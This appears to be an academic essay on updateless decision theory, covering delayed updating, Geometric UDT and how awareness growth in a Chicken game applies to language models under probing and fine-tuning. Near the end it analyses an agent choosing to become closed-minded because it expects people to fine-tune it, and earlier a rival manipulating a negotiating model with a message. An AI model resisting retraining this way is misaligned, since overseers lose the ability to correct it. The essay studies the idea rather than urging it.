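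Paying is worth an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a week under the prior. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying forever, even though it knows that the coin landed tails.

His second example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for being the kind that updates on evidence. An agent that starts with a 50% probability of living there may refuse Omega's offer in order to please the lizards, even after it learns that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior includes many possibilities as strange as this one. An updateless agent may keep making sacrifices for them indefinitely.

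One of Demski's remedies is for the agent to update after a delay. At any time, it follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs at some earlier time, and that earlier time also moves forward without limit. The agent keeps some of the benefits of commitment but eventually accepts every fact.

In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one commenter suggested that the real problem is a bad prior, since a reasonable one would give Lizard World very little weight. Another pointed out that worlds punishing a policy might balance worlds rewarding it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but doubted that these effects would cancel completely.

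A third critic argued that no general method can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, because any update gives up some of the benefit of commitment. Demski answered that an agent facing the same offer many times can accept it on some occasions and refuse it on others. In his toy calculation, an agent with $500 expects five calls from Omega and wants to maximise the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. It should pay twice, which leaves it with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails. The critic replied that each decision still requires a choice between learning and commitment.

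The original proposal let an agent revise its prior only on becoming aware of new possibilities or reflecting on how priors should be set. Demski's delayed updating adds ordinary evidence as a third reason, which can shorten the time for which prior awareness matters. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against the same driver every week, and has always given crazy predictors a probability of 0.05. On the original proposal, she dares every week unless she changes her mind about how to set priors. With delayed updating, she eventually counts the early crashes as evidence that he is crazy, and swerves. Whether she was aware at the start that he might be crazy then affects only the early weeks.

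In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski treats the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses. The fallback is what an agent that updates would do. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, considering only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off.

In Chicken, this rule makes prior awareness irrelevant once Alice has thought of crazy predictors. The fallback is worth −1 whether the predictor is normal or crazy. Always daring gains 1 if he is normal but loses 9 if he is crazy, so the rule excludes it and Alice swerves, even if the probability that he is crazy is one in a million. This protects her from crashes, but she loses the whole benefit of commitment as soon as she thinks of one predictor who would ignore it.

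### A network that starts to consider crazy predictors

In most formal work on learners whose awareness grows, the learner has an explicit record of what it is aware of. The learner in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) has a diagram of its decision problem and adds variables and actions to it as it discovers them. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a table of values for the states it knows. When the agent reaches a state it had not known existed, it gives that state the average of the known values. A language model has no such diagram or table, so applying open-mindedness to one means reasoning from the definitions rather than reporting an experiment.

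Suppose a network with the same payoffs as Alice negotiates for its users and adopts a policy of always daring. When it adopts the policy, it writes nothing about opponents who would dare regardless. Its developers then fine-tune it on ten transcripts of negotiations with stubborn opponents, and it begins to reason about crazy predictors in new situations.

If the network was already aware that predictors might be crazy and gave this a probability of 0.05, it should keep its plan to dare. The fine-tuning has made it discuss a possibility that its policy already allowed for. If it was not aware of this possibility and now judges that the prior should have been one half, it should swerve. The network's outputs before and after fine-tuning may not show which case applies.

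However, prior awareness changes the decision only if the two priors fall on opposite sides of 1/10. An agent that sets priors by a fixed method would reach the same prior whether it thought of crazy predictors early or late. The priors can differ if, for example, the network absorbed 0.05 from its pretraining text and now sets priors by explicit reasoning. But such a network might also reconsider the 0.05, since the original proposal allows agents to revise priors by reflecting on how to set them. It could then decide to swerve even if the only new thing it had become aware of was a better method.

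### If the possibility was encoded but not deployed

The hardest case is a network that already computed something about crazy predictors in its inner layers but did not use it when choosing its policy. For example, a probe might read an estimate of 0.05 from the network's activity. The definitions of open-mindedness take an agent's awareness as given, so how we judge this case depends on which account of awareness we add to them.

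| Reading | Was the possibility in view? | Prior | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the concepts is enough | Yes | 0.05, as encoded | Dare |
| The agent must be able to use the possibility in its decision | No | 0.5, set afresh | Swerve |
| The agent must be able to use it, but its encoded estimate shows what the prior should have been | No | 0.05, adopted now | Dare |

The first reading follows Elliott's definition of awareness, and the second follows Steele and Stefánsson's. On the third reading, as on the second, the network was unaware, but the resulting policy is the same as on the first. Classifying the network as unaware is therefore not enough to show that it should change its policy.

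If the encoded estimate had been 0.3 instead, the network should also swerve under the first reading. Its original policy would have been a mistake by its own prior, because the policy ignored an estimate the network had already made. Correcting that mistake would not require open-mindedness, since any updateless agent should follow the policy that its prior favours.

A probe may also fail to yield a single usable number. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, produced a network whose history gives two very different answers. They trained small transformers to predict labels of 0 or 1 for 16 ordered positions. Most sequences fitted a threshold rule, in which the label is 1 from some position upwards, while a quarter followed an interval rule, in which the label is 1 only between two positions.

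After further training without any interval sequences, the probability of an interval rule implied by the networks' predictions fell from 0.25 to 10^−7.4, or about 1 in 25 million. But the evidence for an interval rule could still be decoded from their internal activity, and resuming the original training restored the old behaviour within 200 to 600 steps.

If a network's estimate for crazy predictors had the same history, the network should swerve under a prior of 0.25 and dare under a prior of 1 in 25 million. To choose between these priors, we would have to decide whether the updateless agent's starting point was before or after the second stage of training. We could not determine this from the decoded activity.

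The same study includes a behavioural test for distinguishing a possibility that has low probability from one that is missing altogether. Suppose the labels fit a threshold rule except for a few unexpected zeros near the top. If a predictor includes interval rules, even at a probability of 0.005, its predictions change sharply above the interval's upper end and hardly at all well below it. A predictor without interval rules accounts for the zeros as a shift in the threshold, so its predictions also change below the interval's upper end.

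Li and colleagues found the second pattern in all 14 language models they tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The match was imperfect, because the models also responded somewhat to how the zeros were arranged, which a predictor without interval rules would not do. Their result concerns one artificial task and fairly small models, but the method could be adapted to Chicken.

A researcher could show the network past games in which a driver dared against opponents known never to swerve. A network already aware of crazy predictors should come to expect him to dare against any opponent. A network unaware of them would have to explain his behaviour in another way, perhaps as a failure of prediction. The researcher would need to run this test before fine-tuning and avoid describing crazy predictors in the prompt, since the description could introduce the idea to the network.

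### Revisions that a rival triggers

In the original game, a rival can make Alice think of crazy predictors only by daring. Against a language model, he might only need to send a message saying that some drivers never swerve. As with other prompts, the message might select a possibility the network already has or supply a new one.

If the network already gave crazy predictors a probability of 0.05, the message should not change its policy. A normal predictor foresees this and swerves. If the possibility is new to the network and it sets the prior at one half, the network swerves, and a normal predictor gains by sending the message and daring. So the network's earlier awareness determines whether a normal predictor can exploit it.

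Misclassifying the network lowers its expected payoff in either direction. If it was already aware of the possibility and gave it a probability of 0.05, but treats the message as a discovery and resets its prior to one half, it swerves and gets −1, when daring would have averaged −0.5. If it was unaware and should now use one half, but treats the message as a reminder, it dares and averages −5 instead of −1. With these numbers, the second mistake loses eight times as much as the first. But a normal predictor can profit only from the first mistake, and he can cause it again in every new conversation.

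Developers could reduce the problem by raising such possibilities before the network commits to anything. The network would then set one prior for crazy predictors, and a later message about them would be only a reminder. This works only for possibilities the developers think of in advance.

### Fine-tuning as a change from outside

Macé and colleagues describe an agent that revises its own prior using its current judgment, but in fine-tuning, other people choose the examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to fit them. Fine-tuning may expand what the network is aware of, but it can also change the network's preferences, its method of setting priors or its policy directly.

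For example, suppose the fine-tuning makes the network treat a crash as worth −30 instead of −10. With the probability of a crazy predictor at 0.05, daring is now worth −1.5, so the network swerves. Only its preferences have changed, while its awareness and its prior are the same. The ten transcripts might instead have taught it to give way in any negotiation, without making it represent a crazy predictor. A change from daring to swerving is therefore weak evidence of awareness growth.

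Training can change a prior in the same direct way. Removing the interval sequences from the small transformers' training data lowered the probability the models gave to interval rules by a factor of about six million. The researchers chose the data and so caused this change, so it would be misleading to describe it as an agent working out what its prior should have been.

If fine-tuning replaces the network's preferences or its standards for setting priors, "by its current lights" refers to a different agent's judgment. That agent may have no reason to honour the old commitment, and the original agent may have had none to accept the revision. Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded if it expected that staying open-minded would lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. An agent could have this reason to become closed-minded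 if it expected other people to fine-tune it.

Comparing the fine-tuned network with the original would help to separate the two cases. A researcher could describe crazy predictors to the original network, ask it to set a prior for them and see which policy it chooses. If it sets about the same prior as the fine-tuned version and also swerves, the fine-tuning probably led to a revision that the original agent would have made itself. If it understands the possibility, gives it a probability of 0.05 and still dares, the fine-tuning changed more than the agent's awareness.
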